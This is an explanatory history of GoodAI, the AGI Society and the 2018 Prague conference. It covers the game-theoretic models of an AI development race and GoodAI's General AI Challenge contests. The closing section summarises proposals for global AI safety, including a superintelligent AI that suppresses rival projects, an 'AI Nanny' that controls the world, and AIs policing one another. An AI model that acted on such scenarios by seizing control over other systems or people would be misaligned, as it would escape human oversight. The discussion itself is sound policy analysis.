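# GoodAI, the AGI Society and the 2018 Human-Level AI Conference in Prague

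## The AGI Society and GoodAI

GoodAI is a company in Prague that the video-game developer Marek Rosa founded to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The Artificial General Intelligence Society, or AGI Society, is an American non-profit that organises a yearly scientific conference on AGI. Their connection began in July 2015, when Rosa gave money to the Society's conference in Berlin. Over the next three years GoodAI ran workshops on the danger of a race between AI developers and launched a prize contest, the General AI Challenge. In August 2018 it brought the Society's conference to Prague as part of a larger meeting, the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI 2018).

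### AGI and narrow AI

The word "general" distinguishes AGI from what AGI researchers call narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. Rosa (2015), in *GoodAI is heading to the AGI-15 conference in Berlin!*, gave self-driving cars, chess programs and facial recognition as examples. A chess program may beat any human player but be unable to learn to drive. An AGI would have to learn both, as well as new tasks, much as a person does. GoodAI usually called AGI "general AI".

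The people who adopted the new name saw it as a return to an old goal. On its page for the Prague conference, the AGI Society (2018) wrote that the founders of AI in the mid-twentieth century had wanted to build "thinking machines", and that most researchers later turned to narrow problems because the original one proved so hard. This account comes from researchers who still pursued the original goal, but it explains why they wanted their own meetings. The AGI Conference's *Call for Papers* for 2017 welcomed work on anything from robotics to philosophy, provided each paper contributed specifically to the development of AGI.

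### From a workshop to a yearly conference

These researchers first met under the AGI name at a workshop on 20 and 21 May 2006 in Bethesda, Maryland, just outside Washington. Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang, who edited the workshop's proceedings, still lead the Society. The first full conference followed in March 2008 at the University of Memphis. The conference then became annual, and its locations included Lugano, Oxford, Beijing and Quebec City before Berlin in 2015.

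The Society has not numbered its conferences consistently. Its page for the Prague conference dates "the first one" to 2006, which would make Prague the twelfth. But the proceedings show that Prague was the eleventh. *Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a page in dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, counts Memphis in 2008 as the first conference and lists the 2006 meeting as an unnumbered workshop. The organisers used the same numbering when they advertised Melbourne in 2017 as the tenth conference and San Francisco in 2026 as the nineteenth.

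The Prague page also says the Society has organised the meetings since 2006, which cannot be right either. According to the AGI Society's *Governance* page, the first board of directors took office in September 2011, shortly after the Society was founded. The workshop and at least the first three conferences therefore predate the Society, which now runs the meetings.

The Society, which has its legal seat in Delaware, exists to promote the study and design of AGI systems. It runs the conference, publishes the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, and tries to keep researchers in touch with one another and the public informed. It describes itself as a collection of independent researchers, theorists and developers. All six directors listed on its *Leadership & Board* page sat on the original board of eight. Goertzel, who also heads the AI company SingularityNET, is chair. Wang is vice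 chair and edits the journal, and Matt Iklé is treasurer. The other three are Marcus Hutter, known for mathematical work on general intelligence, Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University, and Joscha Bach, who directs the California Institute for Machine Consciousness.

Sponsors help pay for the meetings, and the sums are small by the standards of the AI industry. For the 2011 conference in Mountain View, the AGI Conference's *Sponsors* page listed prices from $2,000 for silver sponsors to $8,000 for platinum. Platinum sponsors received eight free tickets, a booth in the foyer and thanks from the stage. Google took part that year, as did the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main scientific society in the field, and KurzweilAI, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website for science news and futurism. Universities sometimes helped as well. Two research centres at Peking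 University hosted the 2013 meeting. The Society also takes donations, including in cryptocurrency.

The prizes were on the same scale. In 2013 KurzweilAI put up $1,000 for the best paper and another $1,000 for the best idea, according to the AGI Conference's *Prizes* page. A company with millions to spend on AGI could get noticed in this circle very cheaply.

### Rosa's money and GoodAI's mission

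Rosa made his money from games as the founder of the studio Keen Software House. Its great success was *Space Engineers*, a game about building ships and stations in space, which had sold more than 2.5 million copies by August 2018, according to the biography accompanying *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018* (Rosa, 2018). Rosa has said that AGI has been his ambition since he was 15. In January 2014, with the game selling well, he set up a team inside the studio to work only on AGI.

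Rosa (2015) told the studio's followers about the project that April in *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment*. The team then had 15 computer scientists and engineers, and Rosa wanted at least 30. He planned to move the project into a separate company, partly because running it within a games studio might confuse business partners. He announced the new company, GoodAI, on 7 July 2015 and remained chief executive of both firms.

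Rosa (2016) reported in *GoodAI One Year Later* that he had kept adding to the initial $10 million and meant always to hold at least that much in reserve. He had earlier suggested raising venture capital or selling shares to the public, and he expected that businesses would one day pay royalties to use GoodAI's software in robots and other products. By August 2016 GoodAI also had a consulting arm, but it still described itself as self-funded. This gave it unusual freedom, and in the AI Business interview *Marek Rosa and GoodAI*, Rosa spoke of the luxury of doing basic research without having to turn out a product within a year or two. It also made GoodAI entirely dependent on his fortune and interests.

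*Space Engineers* was still on sale as an unfinished "early access" game, and some players complained under Rosa's blog posts that they had paid for a game and were getting an AI laboratory. Rosa had already addressed this concern in the April post, writing that the game teams had more money than they could spend in years.

He wanted to use it to build what he called an artificial brain. The brain would receive data from sensors, send commands to motors, and get a positive or negative reward signal for its actions. It would learn temporal patterns in the data and predict what would happen next, over spans as short as 10 milliseconds. It would use these predictions to build a model of the world, layer by layer, and then choose the behaviour most likely to bring reward. Like a small child, it would begin with a few reflexes and no knowledge.

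The early results were a long way from that. *Announcing GoodAI* (Rosa, 2015) listed two milestones reached so far. One program had learned a simple bat-and-ball game from screen pixels and a reward signal. Another could finish a maze game in which the reward came only after a series of correct steps, so it had to work towards intermediate goals. Rosa estimated in spring 2015 that human-level intelligence was at least ten years away.

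GoodAI released its main tool, Brain Simulator, on the day of the announcement, free for non-commercial use. It was a visual editor in which users connected ready-made modules, such as image recognition, working memory or prediction, into a design for a brain. Rosa intended to build it into *Space Engineers* and its sister game *Medieval Engineers*, so that players could train a character, such as a peasant, by rewarding and punishing it or by letting it imitate them. GoodAI's researchers would then have a very large number of players training the AI without pay.

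By the summer of 2016, GoodAI had shifted its emphasis from connecting modules to the order in which a machine should learn things. It treated intelligence as a search for solutions to problems, and each skill as a way to narrow the search for the next one. It was drawing up a list of the skills an AI would need to reach human level, along with a "School for AI", a planned sequence of lessons meant to save the machine from rediscovering what people already know.

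The mission statement that year was to develop general AI "as fast as possible – to help humanity and understand the universe". Rosa wanted to move quickly because he thought a machine as capable as a clever person could be told to improve its own hardware and software repeatedly, until it far exceeded human ability and could work on disease, ageing or space travel. He also saw commercial potential, and wrote that a dollar invested in an AI company might come to be worth millions of times as much.

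GoodAI gave risk little attention at first. The April 2015 post acknowledged "some risks" but left them to be dealt with "when the time comes". The tone changed within months. That autumn Rosa visited Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book on superintelligent machines had brought the subject to a wide audience. In *GoodAI is heading to North America*, Rosa (2015) wrote that the conversation had strengthened his commitment to building relationships with other researchers, and that Bostrom had gently reminded him not to take AGI lightly. He added that GoodAI did not want to develop the technology in secret. By August 2016 one of the company's four working groups dealt with AI safety. The mission still included the phrase "as fast as possible", which was awkward because the company was about to start warning others against a race.

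### The sponsorship of 2015 and what followed

The Berlin conference, AGI-15, opened on 22 July 2015, two weeks after GoodAI's public launch. Rosa gave it $10,000, which was a thousandth of his initial investment in GoodAI but more than the top sponsorship had cost in 2011. He also sent about 25 people by bus and called it the first conference for the whole team. They gave a tutorial on Brain Simulator, the company's first product.

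The AGI Society's *Sponsors* page for Berlin lists GoodAI first. The other sponsors were Kurzweil AI, the robot maker Hanson Robotics, the Dahlem Center for Intelligent Systems and the OpenCog Foundation, which supports an open-source AGI project and to which Goertzel belonged. Part of the Society's support therefore came from its own chairman's circle, and a new sponsor with independent funds must have been welcome.

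It is unclear whether GoodAI helped fund the next two conferences. In 2016 the Society met in New York as part of HLAI 2016, the first joint meeting of this kind. The other events there were a conference on designs for whole minds modelled on the brain, a workshop series on combining neural networks with explicit logic, and another on AI and cognition. HLAI 2016 had supporters, but the text of its sponsor page does not name them. The call for papers for Melbourne in 2017 lists chairs and organisers from the OpenCog Foundation and from universities in Australia, Russia and the United States, but none from GoodAI. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* for that year does not mention the company either. Neither document is a list of donors, so GoodAI may still have given money.

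The link is clear again in 2018, when GoodAI's staff organised the Prague meeting. The AGI Society's *Sponsors* page for the 2019 conference in Shenzhen does not list GoodAI. It names the publisher Springer Nature, Hanson Robotics, the OpenCog Foundation, SingularityNET and the company Singularity Studio. On this evidence, GoodAI supported the Society in two separate years, and the documents do not show whether it did so in between.

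### Both organisations today

The conference series has continued without GoodAI. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), was among the keynote speakers in 2025. The nineteenth conference, AGI-26, was scheduled for 27 to 30 July 2026 at San Francisco State University. According to the AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference*, more than 500 people now attend each year, in person or online. The paper prizes remain modest, at $3,500 in total for 2025, but the programme now includes a dedicated day for investors. The AGI Society (2026) announced the investor day in a press release with a SingularityNET contact address.

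AGI, the Society's subject, has become central to the AI industry. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objected that neither man had given a definition or a test, and compared the model's results with tests that researchers had proposed, including ARC-AGI-3, in which a program must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, which shows how much a verdict can depend on how the test is run. The Society has also begun to organise local chapters. On a newer page about itself, it describes its mission as helping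 society "through the transition to AGI", whereas it used to mention only promoting research.

GoodAI moved back towards games. Its research staff had already shrunk from 30 in August 2016 to 20 two years later. In the current biography on his blog, Rosa still gives AGI as the reason he founded the company, but says he now works on *Space Engineers 2* and its engine; *AI People*, a game with AI-run characters; and autonomous agents in general. Some of these agents control characters in the games, which is close to what he had promised players in 2015, and others are meant to fly drones in swarms.

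## Why GoodAI worried about an AI race

GoodAI used "AI race" to mean a competition to be first with a transformative AI, a system powerful enough to change society quickly and dramatically. In the interview *The General AI Challenge*, Rosa told Tara Chklovski (2018) that some person, company or country would want the best AI in the world and would then use it however they liked. He said the race might have one winner and leave everyone else a loser, or it might grow so heated that the rivals killed each other before anyone finished. GoodAI's workshop reports concentrated on two less dramatic possibilities, that developers might neglect safety to finish sooner and that the benefits might go to a select few.

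"Racing to the Precipice" presents a mathematical model of the first of these worries. The paper is at the top of the reference list in GoodAI's first workshop report, "Avoiding the Precipice", which took part of its title from the paper. Bostrom, whom Rosa had visited in 2015, was one of its three authors.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team's capability is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

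A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when e = 0 and as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a team can gain a great deal by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

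In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then face the same problem and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. At the equilibrium the two are equal:

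se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en).

This holds when μ < en, and the risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). For larger μ the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case where teams do not know their own capability, because groups knew what staff and money they had but had little idea how hard AI was or which approach would lead to it.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, x. More capable teams take more care, choosing a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, so the risk is high only when even that team is weak. The overall risk is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] as long as μ is below en − e + 1.

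In the third case all capabilities are public, and the teams' choices depend on the gap Δ between the top two. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal at s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it (again up to 1). If the rival is close, the leader has to give up nearly all its precautions. The overall risk is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] when μ < e. For larger μ there is an extra term, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ].

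These formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Setting | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every column, and ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Private and public information are equally safe in two rows. In the other rows, public information is safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when enmity is high and skill counts for more.

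Nobody knows how to measure e or μ, so the model's numbers are not a forecast. Its basic mechanism has held up well, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper on the economics of the race, cites the model for its account of how a prize for arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe, and treats underinvestment in safety as a familiar result.

The effect of extra teams is less certain. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumed that every competitor ends up with a usable product and that the most reckless one determines the risk for all. The risk is then highest with two competitors, provided that none values winning more than it fears catastrophe. In one version of Polborn's example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 0.42 with two competitors to 0.32 with five, because a small gain in power is less likely to decide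 the contest when there are many competitors. In the 2013 model, the risk mostly rises with the number of teams, although it can fall when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot.

### The Roadmap Institute and the Prague workshop

GoodAI approached the problem through its AI Roadmap Institute, which it presented in December 2016 at a workshop of the NIPS machine-learning conference in Barcelona. The institute was meant to collect different groups' plans for reaching AGI and compare them in a common framework. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* page distinguishes research roadmaps, which cover how to get to general AI, from safety roadmaps, which cover how to protect humanity and what might happen afterwards.

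The institute had close ties to GoodAI, although the company called it independent. Rosa had founded it, and its executive director, Jan Feyereisl, was a senior research scientist at GoodAI. Most of the others GoodAI listed as part of the institute's team also worked for the company. The rest were outside collaborators and advisers, including the games researcher Julian Togelius of New York University and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who writes on AI safety.

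The first race workshop took place at GoodAI's office in Prague on 29 May 2017. Six people took part, and all of them signed the report, *Avoiding the Precipice* by Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017). Four were from GoodAI and one was from Masaryk University in Brno. The sixth, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had earlier thanked him for his comments on their 2013 model.

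The group used two kinds of roadmap. The first was a timeline of events leading to the creation of AGI, which listed for each stage the people or organisations involved, what they might do, and what could go wrong. The second was a branching diagram that GoodAI had drawn before the meeting. It started with a hypothetical company, C1, having built the first AGI. Each point was a state of the world, and each link was a decision by C1, a government, a rogue actor or someone else. Traffic-light colours showed how good or bad the outcomes were.

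Afanasjeva and colleagues offered these as vivid examples and did not try to cover every possibility. They also had difficulty with timing, because a plan for the next few years looks very different from one for the next century. One suggestion was to plan with probabilities, such as a 25% chance of general AI within 15 years and a 75% chance that it would take between 15 and 400 years. They also worried that if developers kept raising false alarms about AGI being near, people might stop believing them and be unprepared when it came.

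Most of their remedies involved cooperation. Companies could begin with matters of little commercial importance, such as training talent or working with safety researchers, and take on more as trust grew. A roadmap can show where such steps would fit, but not why a company would take them when a rival might not. The group recognised this and said that strong enough incentives had yet to be found, which was one reason it turned the question into a public contest.

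### Tokyo: guiding the race

The second workshop, on 13 October 2017, drew a wider range of people. GoodAI held it at the Tokyo office of the AI company Araya, just after a symposium on AI and society in the city. Only two of the 14 participants came from GoodAI, Rosa and the chief operating officer, Olga Afanasjeva. The others included Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who supports research on existential risk, Stephen Cave of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Danit Gal of Peking University, and Hiroshi Yamakawa of the Dwango AI Laboratory. Nobody came from DeepMind or OpenAI, whose conduct would matter greatly in any race.

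The report by Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership describes three paths AI might take. On the first, one developer builds a transformative AGI and gets years ahead of everyone else. This is the winner-takes-all race, which the 2013 model fits best. The second leads to a "Swiss Army knife" AGI, made up of many expert components. Different organisations might control different parts, so power would be more evenly spread. On the third, AI remains narrow and companies compete to build the best system for each task.

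The report's working assumption was that the world of 2017 was on the narrow path, with companies competing mainly for talent. At some point, "possibly 15 years" away (about 2032), there would be a widely recognised race to an AGI able to improve itself, and the winner would take all. The report also listed counter-assumptions, including that the race might still be incremental in 15 years' time. Open competition for AGI began well before 2032. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, describes companies around the world as racing to build AGI, with that goal made explicit. It is still unknown whether one winner will take everything.

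The Tokyo meeting also changed GoodAI's aim. Some participants pointed out that competition is natural, helps people focus and brings out the best solutions. Rosa and colleagues concluded that it might be better to manage or guide the race than to avoid it. They announced that the contest round planned as "AI Race Avoidance" would probably be renamed, and it became "Solving the AI Race".

The change fits the model, in which the harm comes from teams giving up safety to win, and they do this because losing is so bad for them. One of the Tokyo proposals was to make it acceptable to come second, with more than one developer surviving and using AI. This amounts to lowering e, and in the two-team example halving e removes the risk entirely when capabilities are unknown. The participants also considered a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which developers write the rules as if they did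 not expect to win. This resembles the no-information case, except that real developers would again know roughly where they stood as soon as the exercise ended.

### Openness about goals and openness about progress

In Prague, GoodAI's researchers called transparency an essential part of solving the problem, and in Tokyo the advice was to be as open as possible about roadmaps and motives. But in the model GoodAI relied on, teams that know more about capabilities can be more dangerous.

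Part of the conflict disappears because the dangerous knowledge in the model concerns capability, while GoodAI mostly wanted developers to be open about their values and goals, so that others could predict their behaviour and trust them. Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (2017), which was also on the Prague reading list. He judged openness about goals and safety measures to be plausibly good both for people alive today and for future generations. The best of the Prague ideas, a sort of safety helpline, kept the two kinds of information apart by letting any developer consult it anonymously without revealing what they were working on.

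But the Roadmap Institute was also meant to measure progress towards AGI, and a detailed roadmap may well reveal how far a group has got. GoodAI did not have a full answer to this problem. Afanasjeva and colleagues admitted, citing the model, that some intuitive forms of cooperation might reduce safety, and the Tokyo report left open how much transparency would be best.

Later work has been more favorable to openness about capability. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Their model of two states allows for luck, with a number m measuring how decisive a lead is. When m is very large, the model gives the 2013 result. When luck matters more, public knowledge of capabilities becomes safer than private knowledge, which happens in their main example once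 m falls below about 6. A state may stop competing if it sees that it is far behind, but may take risks if it only fears that it is behind. They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States built up its arsenal quickly because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a still newer model, in which two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full racing. Safety research advances at its own slower pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms can "pace" by moving only as fast as safety research does. If the risk is low, they race anyway. If it is high, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot. At intermediate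 levels, either is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

In this middle range, secrecy matters. Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that can hide a new system from their rival until they deploy it. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. Suppose also that the discount rate is 3, safety advances at half of full racing speed, and disaster strikes at a rate of 0.9 whenever a firm gets ahead of safety. Pacing is then worth 0.40 times the starting profit rate to each firm. Racing instead is worth only 0.34 times that rate if the rival notices at once and starts racing too, but 0.42 times if the rival never notices. A firm therefore does better by racing if it can stay hidden for more than about 0.6 units of time.

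This reverses the 2013 warning because the firms in the newer model can react to each other. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close only adds to the pressure. The newer model seems more realistic for companies that compete in the same market year after year. It supports GoodAI's instinct about transparency and extends it to capabilities, where GoodAI was least clear. But openness cannot keep firms from racing when they think the danger is small.

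### Speed, caution and the fear of regulation

GoodAI's other difficulty was that it was itself in a hurry to build general AI. According to GoodAI's list of events, the Roadmap Institute held a session called "How to get to general AI fast?" at a conference in Berlin on 10 May 2017, less than three weeks before the Prague workshop.

Rosa answered the objection in a 2017 interview with Red Herring, a technology magazine. He argued that general AI would have its creator's values, so it was important that well-meaning developers built it before "some villain" did. He said they should work hard on both algorithms and safety and not delay without reason, but should test a powerful system properly before deploying it.

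The distinction between fast research and hasty deployment is reasonable, but a careful developer may still lose the race if testing takes time, which is the central trade-off in the 2013 model. The point about villains is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a developer who thinks this way about rivals has a high e, which leads teams to cut corners. Others in the race can use the same argument. Good intentions do not exempt anyone, as Rosa and colleagues acknowledged when they wrote that a race may develop whatever the participants' motives, including the wish to help humanity. GoodAI was probably too small for its own pace to make much difference.

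The company also worried about frightening people. The Tokyo report argued that alarm in the media could damage discussion and lead to excessive regulation, which developers might evade, much as bans on alcohol and gambling push them into illegal markets. It accepted that well-designed rules can reduce harm. Still, GoodAI was one of the developers that such rules would have restricted, and its case for action depended on persuading people that the danger was serious. The models give some reason to want outside enforcement. Armstrong and colleagues suggested agreements to move teams away from a dangerous equilibrium, and Polborn concluded that coordination or regulation may be necessary.

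Since then, the race has become an argument against regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that opponents of AI rules, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. At the end of that month, AI industry leaders met Trump at the White House. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In the United States, at least, this is far from the over-regulation GoodAI feared.

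## The General AI Challenge and its two rounds

GoodAI launched the General AI Challenge on 15 February 2017 with a prize fund of $5 million, which it planned to award over several years. In *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, Rosa (2017) wrote that the company had identified open problems on the way to general AI, and that outside researchers, programmers and hackers might help solve them faster and in more varied ways. He also hoped to find colleagues among the entrants and to reach general AI before the money ran out.

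A sponsor who pays only for results can draw on many people without employing them, but needs a reliable way to recognise a good result. GoodAI judged entries mainly by automatic tests in the first round and entirely by jury in the second.

### Learning by exchanging bytes

The goal of the first round was a program capable of gradual learning, which means reusing skills already learned to pick up new ones faster. GoodAI offered $50,000 in prizes. Of this, $30,000 was for the agents (programs that act and learn by themselves) that solved every test task in the fewest steps. It was split into prizes of $15,000, $10,000 and $5,000. The other $20,000 was for the best ideas, with or without a working agent. Entrants could publish their work, and Microsoft's Czech and Slovak branch gave them free cloud computing.

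The tasks ran in a modified version of CommAI-Env, a training environment from Facebook. *General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) describes how the environment sends the agent one byte at each step, usually standing for a character, along with a reward of −1, 0 or 1. The agent sends one byte back. It gets no instructions and no signal when one task ends and another begins.

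In the simplest task, the environment secretly picks a character, and the agent must always answer with it, whatever the environment sends. Suppose the character is "k". The environment sends "t", the agent answers "a", and the next byte arrives with a reward of −1. The agent tries "f" and gets −1 again, then tries "k" and gets 1. According to the code notes for the General AI Challenge, by default ten correct answers in a row complete one instance of the task, and a wrong answer resets the count. After each completed instance, the environment picks a new character. To pass the task, the agent has to solve several instances, each within a time limit.

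Memorising "k" is therefore useless. The agent has to learn a procedure of trying characters until one earns a reward and then repeating that character. This procedure should also help with later tasks, such as those where the right answer depends on the question. GoodAI called these small exercises micro-tasks and intended them to prepare the agent for harder mini-tasks, such as deciding whether a string of characters follows the rules of a simple grammar.

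Feyereisl and colleagues wrote ρ(α, C) for the number of steps that agent α needs to complete a curriculum C, meaning a series of increasingly difficult tasks. The agent with the lowest ρ would win, provided it finished within 24 hours. If α₁₂ is the same agent after it has learned tasks T₁ and T₂, gradual learning should produce

ρ(α₁₂, T₃) < ρ(α, T₃).

The agent should need fewer steps for the third task because it has learned the first two. It must also avoid "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning something new wipes out an old skill. The condition for this is

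ρ(α₁₂₃, T₂) ≤ c · ρ(α₁₂, T₂),

where c is a constant. After learning T₃, the agent may not need much longer to solve T₂ than it did before. Feyereisl and colleagues accepted that the first inequality is only evidence of gradual learning, since an agent could speed up for other reasons.

### The secret curriculum and the results

A programmer could have beaten the published tasks by writing the solutions into the agent. GoodAI therefore tested the entries on a secret curriculum, a changed and extended version of the public one. According to *Gradual learning*, GoodAI also added a "scrambler" to encourage general solutions and expected it to remove many human biases from the tasks. The scrambler probably replaced familiar characters with arbitrary ones, so that built-in knowledge of words or digits would not help an agent. It also made the test considerably harder.

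Some people doubted from the start that anyone would pass. Frank Buss, a programmer who commented on Rosa's announcement in March 2017, could not solve the simplest task until he looked at the code. He argued that such sparse rewards could hardly teach an agent to add or read a hexadecimal number, so success would depend on whether its programmer had happened to build in the right concepts. Martin Poliak of GoodAI replied that the company had tested the tasks on people, and that some had failed the first few but every task had been solved by someone. He agreed that designing the curriculum was half the problem.

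Buss was right about the outcome. Rosa (2017) reported in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that more than 500 people from 56 countries registered, but only 13 submissions arrived, including eight agents. None completed the secret curriculum, and GoodAI kept the $30,000. The best solved nearly 25% of the tasks, while some spent the whole 24 hours on the first one.

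The best-idea prize had no clear winner either. GoodAI's staff read the papers without looking at the agents' performance and shortlisted six. The final jury combined GoodAI staff with four outsiders, including Tomas Mikolov of Facebook, who had helped design the original environment, and Roman Yampolskiy, an adviser to GoodAI's Roadmap Institute. The jurors found four entries closely comparable and thought all of them needed more work. They named no winner and split the second prize of $7,000 equally among the four, at $1,750 each.

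The four were Dan Barry, a former NASA astronaut who ran a robotics company; Andrés del Campo Novales, a Microsoft engineer who had spent almost 150 hours of his spare time on his entry; Andreas Ipp, a physicist in Vienna; and Susumu Katayama, a Japanese researcher who worked on programs that write other programs. Ipp received the most points and also won a graphics card from Nvidia. Buss had asked Poliak in March whether there would be consolation prizes and was told there would not.

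The 25% is a poor measure of what AI could do in 2017, because some of the difficulty had little to do with learning. GoodAI found that an interface with 256 possible values caused needless technical problems, and that some early tasks moved on too quickly. It planned to use only printable characters next time, give agents more time on each instance, stop agents that were stuck and perhaps add a public leaderboard. It kept the unsolved tasks secret for a second attempt in 2018.

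AI systems have since become far better at learning unfamiliar tasks by interaction, as GPT-6 Astra's 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. But Astra had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, whereas GoodAI had hoped to build ability through a sequence of small lessons.

### A contest for policies

The second round, "Solving the AI Race", ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. GoodAI asked entrants how to prevent the two dangers raised at its workshops, that safety would be neglected and that only a few people would benefit. GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* lists acceptable entries ranging from policies that could be adopted immediately to roadmaps and better ways of framing the problem. Each entry needed a summary of at most two pages and could include a longer text. GoodAI also wanted to publicize the issue and gather as many different ideas as possible.

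The second round drew 194 registrants and 59 submissions, or nearly one submission for every three registrants, compared with about one for every 40 in the first round. The rate was higher no doubt partly because an essay is easier to finish than a learning agent.

GoodAI's staff read everything and passed an anonymised shortlist to a panel that included Rosa and Yampolskiy. The judges gave each entry between 0 and 3 points on five criteria:

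- impact, meaning how much it could improve humanity's chances of a good future
- feasibility
- acceptance, meaning how likely the people involved were to agree to it
- integrity, which covered ethics and fairness to everyone concerned
- novelty

The judges scored the entries separately and then met to choose the winners. Each judge could give an entry up to 15 points, so if the panel simply added up the points, a plan that no AI developer would accept could still have received 12 of the 15.

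After the first round, GoodAI decided to use only objective tests in future programming rounds, because judging technical proposals from limited information had been harder than it expected. The decision did not cover the race round, which involved no programming. Judging was even harder in that round, because nobody could test a plan for the world's AI developers before awarding it a prize, while the 2017 jury could at least see how the agents had performed.

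In *Solving the AI Race finalists*, Rosa (2018) announced $15,000 in prizes on 18 July, with $3,000 for each of three top entries and $2,000 for each of three runners-up. He wrote that the judges had found no complete and robust solution among them.

Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelancer working on a brain-inspired AGI design, won one top prize for an entry on reducing the problems of the race. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger won another for a classification of possible solutions, and Ehrik Aldana won the third for a theory of cooperation between states. Among the runners-up, David Klimek, a business consultant, offered a framework for managing the risks of emerging AI. Morris Stuttard, a screenwriter and novelist, and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers. Gordon Worley, a researcher on AI risk, proposed that the industry regulate itself.

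### Solutions for every AI at once

In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger distinguished local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global ones, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. Most safety research is local. Even a perfectly safe AI in one laboratory does not protect against a dangerous one in another, unless an agreement spreads the method or the safe AI becomes powerful enough to stop its rivals.

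They sorted the global solutions by the number of advanced AIs that would exist. In the first group there would be none, because governments would ban the technology or restrict something it needs, such as the roughly 200 factories then making computer chips. In the second, the first superintelligent AI would prevent others from being created. In the third, many AIs would police one another, much as an immune system keeps a single cell from growing without limit. In the last, humans would become part of the AI, for example through brain implants or digital copies of their minds.

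Turchin and Denkenberger raised serious objections to all four. A ban would need something close to a world government. An AI built to stop foreign projects could provoke a war before anyone switched it on, since shutting down another country's laboratory is an act of aggression. They also considered the "AI Nanny" proposed by Ben Goertzel of the AGI Society, a limited AI that would keep the world under control while people worked out how to build something better. Critics had pointed out that making the nanny safe would require solving most of the original problem. A group of AIs might go to war or fail to stop one of its members from releasing a virus. An AI made partly of humans might produce a stronger AI that no longer needed humans.

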